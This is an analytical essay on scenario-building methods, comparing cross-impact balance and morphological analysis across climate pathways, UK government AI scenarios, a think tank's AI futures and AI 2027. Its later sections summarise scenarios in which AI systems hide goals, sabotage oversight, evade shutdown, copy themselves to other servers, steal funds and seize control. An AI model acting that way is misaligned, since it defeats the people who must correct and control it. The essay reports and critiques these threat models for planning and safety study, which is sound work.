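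In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) used cross-impact balance to score the IPCC's four storylines for internal consistency, then to construct and rank a very large number of other combinations of the same elements. The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The ranking also showed that the IPCC's set underrepresented storylines with highly carbon-intensive development.

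The panel could have revised the scenarios with weaker scores, or kept them because they were useful for some other purpose. The underrepresented type of scenario is a more serious problem for anyone who uses the set to plan for danger, since planners are unlikely to prepare for a kind of future that they rarely see. Schweizer and Kriegler warn that weak consistency checks can artificially narrow the range of futures that people consider. Here the stricter check lengthened the list, because the computer also looked at combinations that the writers had never tried.

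Presentation can also narrow a set of scenarios. Within one storyline family, the IPCC modelled one group of scenarios with rapid advances in coal and another with rapid advances in oil and gas, but merged them into a single fossil-intensive group in the summary for policymakers. No method of generating scenarios could have prevented this, because the merging happened when the results were summarised.

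### The next set of climate pathways

Climate researchers used cross-impact balance again while designing the successors to these storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, this time before the final stories existed. The framework for the pathways already called for five types of world, defined by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. The researchers wanted to know which social and economic trends went with each type.

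The researchers surveyed 74 experts and received 25 replies in time. From these they chose 13 factors, including income per person, extreme poverty, quality of governance and innovation capacity. Only 24% of respondents voted for educational attainment, just below the cutoff, but the researchers kept it because participants at a workshop had discussed it at length. A survey makes the choice of factors more open, but someone still has to judge which ones to include.

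Each of the 13 factors could follow a low, medium or high trend, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations. Scoring every influence takes 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 judgements, and no one person made them all. In 19 separate elicitations, specialists each scored between 108 and 216 influences in their own field. Workshop participants needed an hour or less to score 108, so a single expert would have needed up to about 13 hours for the full matrix. Dividing the work lets specialists stick to what they know. It also means that no individual has to believe all the judgements, and the resulting scenarios may surprise everyone who supplied scores.

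The researchers set their own cut-off, keeping the 1,000 most consistent combinations. These had worst shortfalls of 0 to 9, compared with 93 or more for the least consistent combinations. The Singapore study accepted only shortfalls of zero, a rule that would have excluded a combination with a shortfall of 9. The two studies' totals are not directly comparable, since each factor here receives scores from twelve others instead of four, but the standard for "consistent" was clearly more lenient here.

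All five types of world turned up among the 1,000. In 850 of them, the two challenges were both low, both medium or both high. The mixed worlds, where one challenge was much greater than the other, were rarer. These counts also depended on how the researchers measured the challenges. They tried several measures and found that changing the measure could move combinations from one type to another. They left out the share of people living on coasts because including it shifted combinations towards the world where both challenges are high. They regarded that shift as an artefact, since the factor hardly interacted with the others. They may well have been right, but researchers have to make such decisions themselves, even when they use an algorithm, and the decisions affect which worlds look common.

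This study also comes closest to the repeat run that the others lack. Many factors had more than one scorer, so the researchers could divide the scores into two expert panels and run the analysis on each. Both panels linked poor governance to difficulty in adapting to climate change, but they disagreed about innovation. With the first panel's scores, innovation capacity could be high in a world where emissions were easy to cut but poor governance left many people vulnerable.

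Changing the scorers while keeping the method, factors and definitions fixed left one main finding intact and altered another. The panels were probably not fully independent, because any factor with only one scorer would have had the same scores in both. Two entirely separate groups, each choosing its own factors, would presumably have differed more. Without a similar comparison for the IPCC storylines, no one can tell whether the missing carbon-intensive storyline would have appeared in a second set of scorers' rankings.

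### Four scenarios or six for health workers

The Centre for Workforce Intelligence, which advised the government on how many health and care staff to train in England, came to the method because of a practical problem with using scenarios to test policies. In a review of pharmacists, for instance, it tested six options for reducing the supply of new entrants against four scenarios. A policy that does well in all four looks robust, but it might do badly in a scenario the Centre had not written.

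Graham Willis, the Centre's head of research, lists "Only four scenarios?" among "embarrassing problems" in *Applying scenario methods to health and social care workforce planning*. He presents both the two-axis method and cross-impact balance as part of the solution. The Centre then produced six scenarios with figures attached for Horizon 2035, its project on the skills the whole health and care system would need. Fully Fledged Foresight's *The R&D team shares its knowledge of best practice* (2015) summarises the Centre's technical paper on generating scenarios. That paper describes a check that allows only consistent scenarios into the modelling stage.

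Researchers who favour cross-impact balance count the Centre's 2014 work, along with the Singapore and IPCC studies, as a case where the method found futures that a workshop had missed. The increase from four scenarios to six is weak support for this. The Centre changed several things at once, including how it collected experts' estimates and how much of the workforce it studied, and a larger subject may need more scenarios. The number of scenarios also doesn't measure how much they differ, and six similar ones could cover a narrower range of futures than four.

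### Whose opinions are in the matrix?

In a 2012 comment on Schweizer and Kriegler's study, which he thinks highly of, the scenario researcher Kemp-Benedict made the most important criticism of the method. The worldview of the people who fill in the matrix influences the results. He granted that this happens with many techniques for studying the future, but worried that the formalism of cross-impact balance masks the influence, so readers may not notice it. Readers are more likely to question a story that begins "we think" than a list of combinations from a computer program.

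Supporters reply that the matrix exposes opinions that a workshop leaves hidden. Anybody who doubts that travel pods promote shopping in person can find the score, change it and run the program again. Readers have no comparable way to find out why four sub-groups wrote the stories they did. This reply is convincing, and the checks on Telephone above were possible only because Kurniawan printed his matrix, but it depends on someone actually examining the scores, and a 13-factor study has 1,404 of them. The scores also mean little without the reasons for them, so practitioners recommend writing down an explanation for each. Where experts disagree deeply, analysts can run a separate matrix for each view to avoid an average that nobody holds. Some have done so, though this takes extra work.

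The amount of work cross-impact balance requires may lead to bias. In *The best of both worlds*, Kosow (2016) used documents, interviews and her own observation to study two projects that combined the method with computer models, one of them on Lima's water supply. The unintended effects she lists include a lack of room for creativity and a risk of several kinds of bias when people try to save some of the work. In the Lima project, she also found that the method disempowered the modellers and the group building the scenarios. Kosow concludes that people have to understand the method before they can trace where its scenarios came from. A group that doesn't understand it will find the output harder to question than stories the group wrote itself, even when the full matrix is available.

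Scoring states in pairs is also limiting, because each score records how one state affects another, whatever else is true. For instance, online shopping might spread virtual travel only if the government also paid for the equipment. Workshop writers can state that condition in a sentence, but the matrix has no cell for it. Analysts need experience to work around the problem, for example by redefining a factor.

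The published record also looks better than it should, because a researcher who rechecks a workshop and finds nothing new has little to publish. When reviewers gathered practitioners' experiences in 2020, they found that users generally confirmed the promised gains in consistency, coverage and traceability, but the reviewers could not determine how much of this was due to publication bias. Reports that the method found overlooked futures are also weak evidence of its value, because a program that searches hundreds or millions of combinations will almost always find one that a group with two or four stories didn't write. It is much less certain in advance that the workshop's own scenarios will pass the test, and in Singapore both failed.

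Even that result comes from judging workshop scenarios by cross-impact balance's own standard. Kurniawan does not report asking the workshop participants whether they found his five scenarios believable or what they thought was missing. Rejecting the "virtual everything" scenario as absurd might have pointed to a problem with the matrix, while accepting it and wondering why they hadn't thought of it would have made the case for the algorithm much stronger.

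### Is a calculated scenario more objective?

*Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2014) makes the fullest philosophical case for cross-impact balance. It compares the method with intuitive logics on seven meanings of "objective". Climate models depend on emissions, which in turn depend on socioeconomic scenarios. Researchers have traditionally based the logic of those scenarios on a group's sense of what is plausible, an approach Lloyd and Schweizer call very subjective.

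They also discuss a defence of intuitive logics, which holds that objectivity is an unsuitable standard for scenarios about the future. The idea has some appeal, because no facts about 2100 exist yet for a scenario to match, and what happens will depend partly on what people choose after reading the scenarios. If the purpose is to get managers to imagine more than they otherwise would, a subjective story that unsettles them achieves it, and its lack of objectivity doesn't matter.

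Lloyd and Schweizer reply that a scientific assessment has a different purpose. It seeks knowledge about how the climate system will respond, and that system exists independently of what anyone thinks about it. They conclude that the scenario methods in such assessments should also be objective in all seven senses. Their argument seems right about the purpose, and it explains why the same method may suit an assessment but not a management retreat. It is less convincing about the inputs, because these include judgements about societies, such as that good governance strongly promotes education, and the societies of 2080 may work differently.

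The algorithm makes the step from opinions to scenarios reproducible, which a workshop cannot do, but it doesn't make the opinions themselves reproducible. Anyone who runs the program on Kurniawan's matrix will get the same five scenarios. However, the scores in that matrix depend on who wrote them. Two people who listen to his recording may well write different matrices, and the two panels in the climate study show that different experts can lead to different conclusions.

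Cross-impact balance makes disagreements between threat models easier to trace. If two teams using it get different threats, they can compare matrices and find the scores responsible, whereas two workshop teams would have to argue about whole stories. But if all the scorers come from one profession and share a blind spot, every run of the calculation will reproduce it.

### Consistent futures and likely ones

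At one point Kurniawan infers likelihood from consistency. He argues that a consistent scenario is "highly likely" to be the outcome because the forces that hold it together will go on operating. This confuses how likely a situation is to last with how likely it is to arise. A city where everyone already meets in virtual reality may have little reason to go back to offices and malls, but that isn't evidence that Singapore will become such a city by 2040.

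The scores can't fill that gap. They record only how a state of one factor changes the likelihood of a state of another, compared with having no information about the first factor. If forecasters thought virtual-not-reality ten times as likely as virtual everything, the scenarios containing each would still have a shortfall of zero.

The share of scenarios that include an outcome doesn't measure its probability. Three of Kurniawan's five scenarios include virtual everything, but that doesn't give it a 60% chance. Virtual everything promotes three of the four innovation states equally, and each of the three scenarios has a different one of those states. If he had treated the three states as one, fewer scenarios would have included virtual everything, even if nobody's beliefs about virtual reality had changed. For the same reason, the two challenges going together in 850 of the 1,000 climate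 combinations doesn't mean there is an 85% probability that they will.

Schweizer and Kriegler found that the carbon-intensive storyline was underrepresented, but climate researchers have since disputed whether very coal-heavy futures are plausible at all. Cross-impact balance can't settle that dispute, because it tests whether a storyline is internally consistent, not how likely it is. A world that grows rich on cheap coal may be consistent, since growth raises demand for energy and energy sales pay for new mines, yet still be very unlikely if other sources of power become cheaper.

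Old energy scenarios give some idea of how far a consistent scenario can be from what happens. The Tyndall Centre (2026), a British climate research centre, compared more than 80 UK energy scenarios developed between 2000 and 2009 with the actual outcomes. Many had coal plants with carbon capture operating at scale by 2022, but Britain now generates no electricity from coal, with or without carbon capture. Only one scenario had energy demand falling as far as it did. The comparison covers a single country and doesn't test cross-impact balance. But experts scoring a matrix in 2005 would probably have agreed that strict climate policy promotes carbon capture and that carbon capture keeps coal in use, so a scenario with all three could easily have passed the consistency check.

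A consistency check can pass an unlikely disaster as easily as a likely one, but it may be less likely to pass a brief disaster. The method looks for self-sustaining combinations, which suits trends that last for decades. An abrupt loss of control over AI would be an event, and it might occur while a society was moving between stable arrangements. Analysts can include such an event as a state of some factor, but it will pass the check only if they have also scored enough influences that promote it.

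## AI futures built by morphological analysis

Unlike cross-impact balance, morphological analysis removes only the combinations that contain an incompatible pair of states. This usually leaves far more combinations than anyone could write up, so analysts still have to choose among them.

When there are many factors, judging pairs of states takes less work than judging whole combinations. With n factors of two states each, there are 2ⁿ combinations but only 2n(n − 1) pairs of states from different factors. Nine factors give 512 combinations and 144 pairs. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all the combinations, so a few judgements can change the list a great deal.

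The British government used morphological analysis to build a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and updated it in 2026, after very rapid progress in AI. Comparing the two versions gives a rough test of how much the scenarios change when the method stays the same. A European think tank applied the same technique to its own factors, which gives some idea of what happens when a different team uses it. Neither organisation set out to test the method, and other things changed between the exercises.

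### How 32 combinations became five

The Government Office for Science, the British government's science advisory office, produced its first set of AI scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. More than 70 experts contributed. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method as a hybrid of workshops and morphological analysis.

The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: the capability of the most advanced systems, access to them, their safety, how much people use them, and cooperation between countries. For each factor, it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, these range from systems that respond to requests under human oversight and do not improve themselves to systems that act without human input, set their own goals and improve themselves. The team admitted that having only two outcomes per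 factor was "unrealistically binary" but needed the simplification to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

Clustering also limits which futures the table can contain. The safety factor covers whether people can control AI systems, whether they can interpret them, how the systems cope with new settings, whether the systems' values are aligned with society's, and whether people have put them in charge of critical systems. In the table these are either all good or all bad, so the 2⁵ = 32 combinations don't include a world in which researchers understand their models but still can't align them, though a writer might add it to a narrative later.

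The team tested each outcome against every other and dropped combinations that it found particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The team does not list the incompatible pairs in its account of the method, but there may have been only four. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, though the combinations removed by different pairs can overlap. For example, take one state from each factor and call them A, B, C, D and E. If A cannot occur with B, B with C, C with D, or D with E, exactly 13 combinations survive.

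Experts then voted on the 13 scenarios to help pick a final five that were diverse and interesting, regardless of how likely they were. A different panel could easily have chosen another of the 1,287 possible sets of five from the same shortlist.

The team also left out any largely benign scenario. It wanted to give officials difficult futures against which to test their policies, so it assumed the British government would take no new action. Most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require such action. Leaving out benign scenarios is sensible for a stress test, but it means their absence reflects the purpose of the exercise and is not evidence about the prospects for AI.

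After the vote, the team scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor to restore some of the detail it had removed. Three of the five scenarios have at least one score of 3, halfway between the extremes. The AI "Wild West" scenario, for example, has middling scores for capability and use, so readers cannot tell from its scores which of the original 32 combinations it came from.

### The same method with newer evidence

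The evidence changed a great deal before the Government Office for Science published the next edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It cites measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Chinese companies had also taken the lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth.

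The team rewrote its evidence base from scratch but kept the factors almost unchanged. In response to peer reviewers, it separated job loss from AI use, which made six factors. It also moved constraints such as chip and data shortages from the access factor to capability, and renamed several factors, for example changing "safety" to "security". Six factors with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the 2026 edition reports no new shortlist and describes the elimination and the vote only for the original set. It again has five scenarios.

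An appendix matches the new scenarios with the old ones. The table below uses that matching to list the scores from both editions. It omits labour displacement because the first edition did not score it.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
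| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | merged into Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 5 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 1 |
| (none) | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

(The appendix gives Slow Burn an access score of 2, while the scenario itself has 3.)

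Four of the old scenarios have direct successors, shown in the first four rows. Ten of their 20 scores are the same in both editions. Open Frontier differs from the "Wild West" only in capability. As in the old edition, AI falls short of expectations and does limited harm in Slow Burn, and a few American firms automate office work and keep the profits in Transformation Economy.

The scores are relative, so they hide some of the change. In the 2026 edition, a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The average capability score across the five scenarios fell from 3.6 to 2.6 between the editions, even though AI became far more capable in that time. The low end of the 2023 scale, where systems only respond to requests, was no longer a possible future by 2026, because companies were already selling agents that planned and carried out long tasks.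 New evidence therefore changed the states a lot but hardly changed the list of factors.

The appendix also gives reasons for the larger changes, few of which concern evidence. The team raised the use of AI in the workforce scenario from 3 to 5 because mass job losses would require many firms to adopt it, which was just as true in 2023. It lowered capability in Open Frontier to make the scenario represent a slowdown. It lowered safety in Take-Off from 4 to 1 to fit the scenario's themes and to absorb Unpredictable Advanced AI, which overlapped with it. It also added Augmented Growth, an economic boom in which people keep their jobs and allied countries agree on safety standards. The same office had ruled out largely favourable futures on principle in 2023, but it added this one to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

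Four of the five futures remained recognisable even though the evidence changed enormously. This may be because the team was updating a document that departments across government already used, and people who revise a list tend to keep most of it. The continuity therefore doesn't establish the strong claim that method shapes AI threat portfolios more than evidence does. A fairer test would give the 2026 evidence to people who had never seen the 2023 scenarios and have them start from all 64 combinations. If they also arrived at something like Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the continuity would have to come from the factors or from the subject itself.

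### Misaligned systems in slow and fast futures

The 2026 edition sorts its scenarios by the pace of progress. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues on its current trend in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. This raises the question of whether misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their operators did not intend) occurs only in Take-Off.

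Take-Off describes the most severe case. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, covertly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and controls critical systems because governments in an arms race dismissed the warnings. Its outlook to 2040 mentions an existential threat. This is close to abrupt loss of control, although the loss of control itself comes after 2030.

But in Open Frontier, where capability gets the lowest score, operators also occasionally lose control of AI systems through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread among interacting agents. The rogue systems coordinate many copies of themselves, gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. The harm is much smaller than in Take-Off, but this threat model does not depend on superhuman AI. The appendix identifies Unpredictable Advanced AI and Knife's Edge as the first edition's misalignment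 scenarios, and both had the top score for capability.

The set has a gap in the middle, with no future in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030 and is badly misaligned. The two scenarios in which progress simply continues score high on security (5 for Augmented Growth and 4 for Transformation Economy), and in both, AI systems generally act as their operators intend. Yet the team describes roughly the missing combination in its own review of the evidence, where it writes that no known method reliably aligns models with their operators' intent and that human-level capabilities "will therefore likely precede robust alignment solutions".

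The team might answer that five scenarios cannot cover 64 combinations and were never meant to. It warns readers that points made in one scenario may apply in others, and its outlook for Transformation Economy mentions that a sudden breakthrough after 2030 could bring security risks. That answer is reasonable, but officials who expect current trends to continue will probably start with the two scenarios that match their expectations, and both describe well-behaved systems.

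Transformation Economy does contain the other loss of control, the gradual loss of human influence. AI agents carry out whole projects, and people keep the right of final approval on major decisions but overrule the systems less and less. In the outlook to 2040, people will probably lose power even if the systems remain secure, because they delegate more and more of the important decisions. The scenario has a security score of 4, so a department that measured AI danger by that score would miss this loss of influence.

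Users can narrow the set further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it wanted to know how the health system would cope with advanced AI. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That removed Open Frontier, the only scenario in which moderately capable systems go rogue.

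### Another team, nine factors

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that works on emerging technologies, built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers got the idea of using morphological analysis partly from Norwegian security planning, and became more confident in the choice when they saw that the British government had also used the method.

They first listed 25 factors that could matter for major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. They then shortened the list by keeping factors that were as causally independent of one another as possible. They dropped public backlash and a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan as too far upstream, because these would matter mainly through their effects on other factors. They dropped job losses as too far downstream. Nine factors remained, each a development that either happens or does not.

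| Factor | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably perform well-defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
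| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work accurately |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can obtain a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
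| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have bound themselves to restrict the most dangerous models |

These definitions are more exact than the British ones, and most would let an observer in 2030 tell whether the outcome had occurred. The choice of factors also steers the scenarios towards who is ahead and how governments behave towards one another. Four of the nine factors concern these subjects, which the British table had mostly combined into one. The British team gave job losses their own factor in 2026, but the Centre left them out of its table because they follow largely from what AI systems can do.

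The independence filter makes the list of combinations harder to shorten. Morphological analysis discards combinations containing states that cannot occur together, and the more independent the factors are, the fewer such pairs of states there are. A team that succeeds in choosing independent factors will keep nearly all of its combinations and need some other reason to discard them.

### What the four exclusions remove

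Nine factors with two states each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers checked pairs and triplets of states for any that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and listed four exclusions. The following counts result from treating each exclusion as a ban and applying the four in turn.

| Excluded combination | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| (start) | 512 |
| No scalable alignment, without automated AI research | 384 |
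| US–China arms race, without automated AI research | 320 |
| Clear front-runner and narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement | 280 |
| One pairing of open-weight models with guardrails | 210 |

The order does not affect the final figure. All four together leave 41% of the table, or about 210 of the 512 futures, so logic does not reduce them to a readable number.

Of the exclusions, the one on alignment matters most for a threat portfolio. The researchers reasoned that without automated AI research, systems are less likely to become very capable and act independently, so misalignment would be a smaller danger. Taken literally, the exclusion means that every world without automated research has solved alignment, which can't be what they intended. They more likely meant that the question could be ignored in such worlds. On either reading, the count is 210 and no combination in the table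 represents serious misalignment in a slow-moving world.

The British team judged this differently when it put rogue systems into Open Frontier. The two judgements may not quite contradict each other, because AI speeds up AI research in Open Frontier without fully automating it, and the Centre would count a threefold speed-up as automation. But one of the Centre's own finished narratives gives a reason to doubt its exclusion. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial assistant called Nova that copies itself to rented servers in 2027 and steals cryptocurrency. Nova can do this because its developer trained it to pursue long-term goals, let it work on security software, and then ran it on poorly protected machines. AI that speeds up research might help to produce a model this capable, but the developer could make all three mistakes without it.

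The researchers excluded an arms race without automated research because they thought AI would be unlikely to become a top national security priority unless it was accelerating its own development. This overlooks the possibility that governments will race because they expect such acceleration. In Özcan and colleagues' Arms Race scenario, the American president starts a secret national project in 2026, after a model finds previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Research speeds up dramatically more than a year later. The scenario does not break the rule, because both the arms race and automated research have happened by the end, but a table that records only whether each happened does not show which came first. The rule would also exclude an arms race that began out of fear and never produced automated research, even though it could be just as dangerous.

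The researchers give two definitions of the narrow US lead in the exclusion about front-runners. It is a lead of less than a year over China in the list of factors, but a lead of at least a year in the explanation of the exclusion. The exclusion makes sense with the first definition, because an American company can't be a year ahead of all its competitors and less than a year ahead of its closest Chinese one. With the second, it would rule out a coherent world in which an American company is far ahead of everybody.

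The coding of the open-weights exclusion also seems to contradict the researchers' description of it. They say they left out worlds with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse because misuse was more relevant to policy and they wanted to limit the number of scenarios, not because such worlds were unlikely. But they coded the excluded worlds as having open-weight models and no guardrails against misuse. Guardrails count as present when they are enough to prevent large-scale misuse, so this pair seems to describe the worlds with misuse, which the researchers wanted to keep. Perhaps they wrote down the pair they kept instead of the pair they dropped. The guardrails factor also covers only closed models and biological design tools, so it is a poor measure of what people do with open models. The count is 210 whichever pair they removed.

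The researchers removed the good outcome because it was less useful to their readers, which matters to anyone using the scenarios to think about open models. The British team omitted benign futures in 2023 for a similar reason. Both sets of scenarios leaned towards danger because of their purpose. Neither team hid this, but a minister would not learn it from a briefing that lists only the scenario titles.

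### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The researchers next worked from the top down. They grouped the remaining combinations into clusters, decided which clusters were "must-have", and asked whether changing one factor within a cluster would change the story significantly. They considered growing tension between the US and China essential, among other developments. They wanted about ten scenarios, so as not to overwhelm readers, and settled on ten initial narratives. This stage reduced the number of combinations by a factor of 21, compared with about 2.5 for the earlier exclusions.

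Judgement of this kind is hard to avoid, and the researchers call their approach pragmatic and say that others may not be able to replicate it. But relying on judgement makes the table a smaller part of the method than the figure of 512 suggests. A group without a table might have produced much the same ten futures by asking which ones policymakers most needed to read about.

The stories changed again after twenty experts commented on the drafts. The researchers had first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some commenters suggested that hostile blocs might instead coexist for a long time, so the researchers gave the scenario two endings. After DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models, the researchers changed an ending of the fastest scenario to include a wider range of developers. As in the British update, they used new evidence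 to revise the narratives, and nobody reports rechecking the table to see whether that evidence had made a discarded combination plausible.

The finished work has five scenarios with two endings each. In The Plateau, progress stalls, and open models bring either a modest, useful technology or a wave of cyberattacks. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate, and the endings concern lost jobs and the companies' power over governments. In Diplomacy, the Nova incident leads to either a licensing treaty or an unstable pause. Arms Race ends in either war over Taiwan or a tense balance between three blocs. Take-off ends in either abundance under AI management or a coup by AI systems that had only pretended to share human goals.

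Özcan and colleagues place these five scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development. Readers who come to the work through this chart see something very like a two-by-two matrix, although the scenarios were built from nine factors. The researchers added the axes to summarize the finished scenarios, but the chart makes differences in speed and concentration much easier to see than differences in misalignment, which is on neither axis.

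At the end of the process, the Centre gave each scenario a starting growth rate for the computing power used in the largest training run, from 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-off. The researchers chose these rates to suit the narratives, using outside projections as a guide to what was physically feasible. The resulting curves help a reader compare the scenarios, but they can't be used to check whether any of them is right.

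Both teams also declined to say how likely their scenarios were. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, however, had earlier set out a framework of AI risks for building alternative futures, then surveyed experts from the public and private sectors on how likely and how serious various outcomes were. Some reviewers class their study of high-level AI as morphological analysis and others as cross-impact analysis. The experts were less certain about a future dominated by one powerful AI agent than about one with many interacting agents. They were particularly concerned about failures of alignment and about systems that seek influence. Such surveys help readers distinguish scenarios that experts take seriously from those a team included for variety, but they also introduce the weaknesses of expert estimates.

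### How much the three sets share

The two British scenario sets and the Centre's overlap a good deal. The matches below are judgement calls, because no two scenarios agree on every factor.

| Kind of future | British set, 2023 | Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | British set, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows and harm stays limited | AI Disappoints | The Plateau: A Bright Winter | Slow Burn |
| Open models spread and criminals misuse them | AI "Wild West" | The Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | Open Frontier |
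| A few firms dominate and automate jobs | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big AI, both endings | Transformation Economy |
| Countries agree on safety standards | (none) | Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia | Augmented Growth |
| Very fast progress with unpredictable or misaligned systems | Unpredictable Advanced AI; Knife's Edge | Take-off: Loss of Control | Take-Off |
| Rivalry between states is the main story | (none) | Arms Race, both endings | (part of Take-Off) |

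Four of the six kinds appear in all three sets. The two teams used different factors, kinds of states and rules for discarding combinations, so this overlap is evidence that the results of morphological analysis don't just reflect what a team puts into it. Most of the threats in the 2026 set are also in the Centre's.

The differences follow the choice of factors fairly closely. The Centre devoted four of its nine factors to leadership and relations between states, and two of its five scenarios are mainly about those relations. In the British sets, rivalry is usually in the background. The British team assumed that the government would take no new action, which may also have made a treaty harder to imagine in 2023, when no scenario scored above 3 for cooperation. The Centre treated a treaty as a possible outcome like any other. In the cooperative future that the British team added in 2026,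 as in the Centre's, dangerous incidents push governments to agree on standards.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams had people in common. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised the Centre and later contributed to the 2026 British edition. The Centre's advisers also included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a single detailed story of rapid AI progress. People who study AI futures also read one another's work, and they will include a threat that most of them already have in mind whatever the table looks like.

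Gradual loss of human influence is an example of this. It appears in the Take-off scenario even though none of the Centre's nine factors covers how far people defer to AI. The writers added it themselves. By 2030 in that scenario, the job of human leaders is to approve what AI systems recommend, and in the happier ending people feel that they are no longer in control, even though the systems still look after them. The British table includes the autonomy that people grant to AI as one item within the factor for use, and the threat again appears as a detail of other stories.

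None of the three sets contains a scenario mainly about people gradually losing influence, with a cause, a course and a point after which they can no longer take decisions back. The method could not produce one because delegation was never an independent factor. Adding delegation to the Centre's table would double the number of combinations to 1,024, and the researchers would still have to decide whether any of the new ones were worth turning into a story.

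## AI 2027 and other storyline-based AI futures

*AI 2027*, the best-known story about the future of AI, was written without a table of combinations. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company almost month by month until the company's AI systems either take over or stay under human control. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies, governments and AI systems, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

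Five supporting forecasts covered computing power, security, the goals AI systems might acquire, the date when AI would match the best human programmers, and the speed of progress after that. In Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, one of the authors explains how these fed into the story. The compute forecast came early, and the authors used it almost directly. For the AI's goals, they listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of dates and speed came later, when changing the story to fit them would have required extensive rewriting, so the authors used them mainly to explain choices they had already made.

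The story's timing was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the writing began. His median had moved later by publication, but the story's dates did not change, so the year in the title partly reflects the effort that redrafting would have taken. The authors could still defend 2027 as the single year they considered most likely, although their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. The public easily missed that distinction. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicts AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The authors added a clarification to their website in November 2025.

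Writing a scenario forwards one period at a time can also leave out unlikely events. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The most likely sequence of months is therefore unusually calm. AI 2027 tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks it probably should have included more surprises.

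### A race that ends in takeover

In AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in February 2027, which tightens the race between China and the United States. By September a newer model, Agent-4, has its own goals and plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Safety researchers find signs of sabotage, but China is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its successor gains control of the economy and the military, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

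The loss of control in AI 2027 is abrupt. Only three months pass between the discovery of the sabotage and the month that the AI Futures Project says was probably the last in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. But the AI takes over without ever staging an open coup. It gives excellent advice, and officials come to depend on it and grant it more and more autonomy. This closely resembles the gradual loss of human influence, compressed into a few months and steered by a system with hidden goals. A reader who classifies the story as "rogue AI" could miss how much of the takeover happens with people's agreement.

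AI 2027 keeps other catastrophes in the background, partly because it follows a single storyline. In July 2027, outside evaluators find that a cheaper public model would be dangerously good at helping amateurs make biological weapons, but the model resists attempts to get round its safeguards and the story moves on. By the end of the year, people remember the warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes as false alarms. Because the story ends in a takeover, most of its characters can't die three years earlier, so each earlier danger has to be survivable. The lack of a biological attack in the story therefore doesn't show how likely the authors thought one was.

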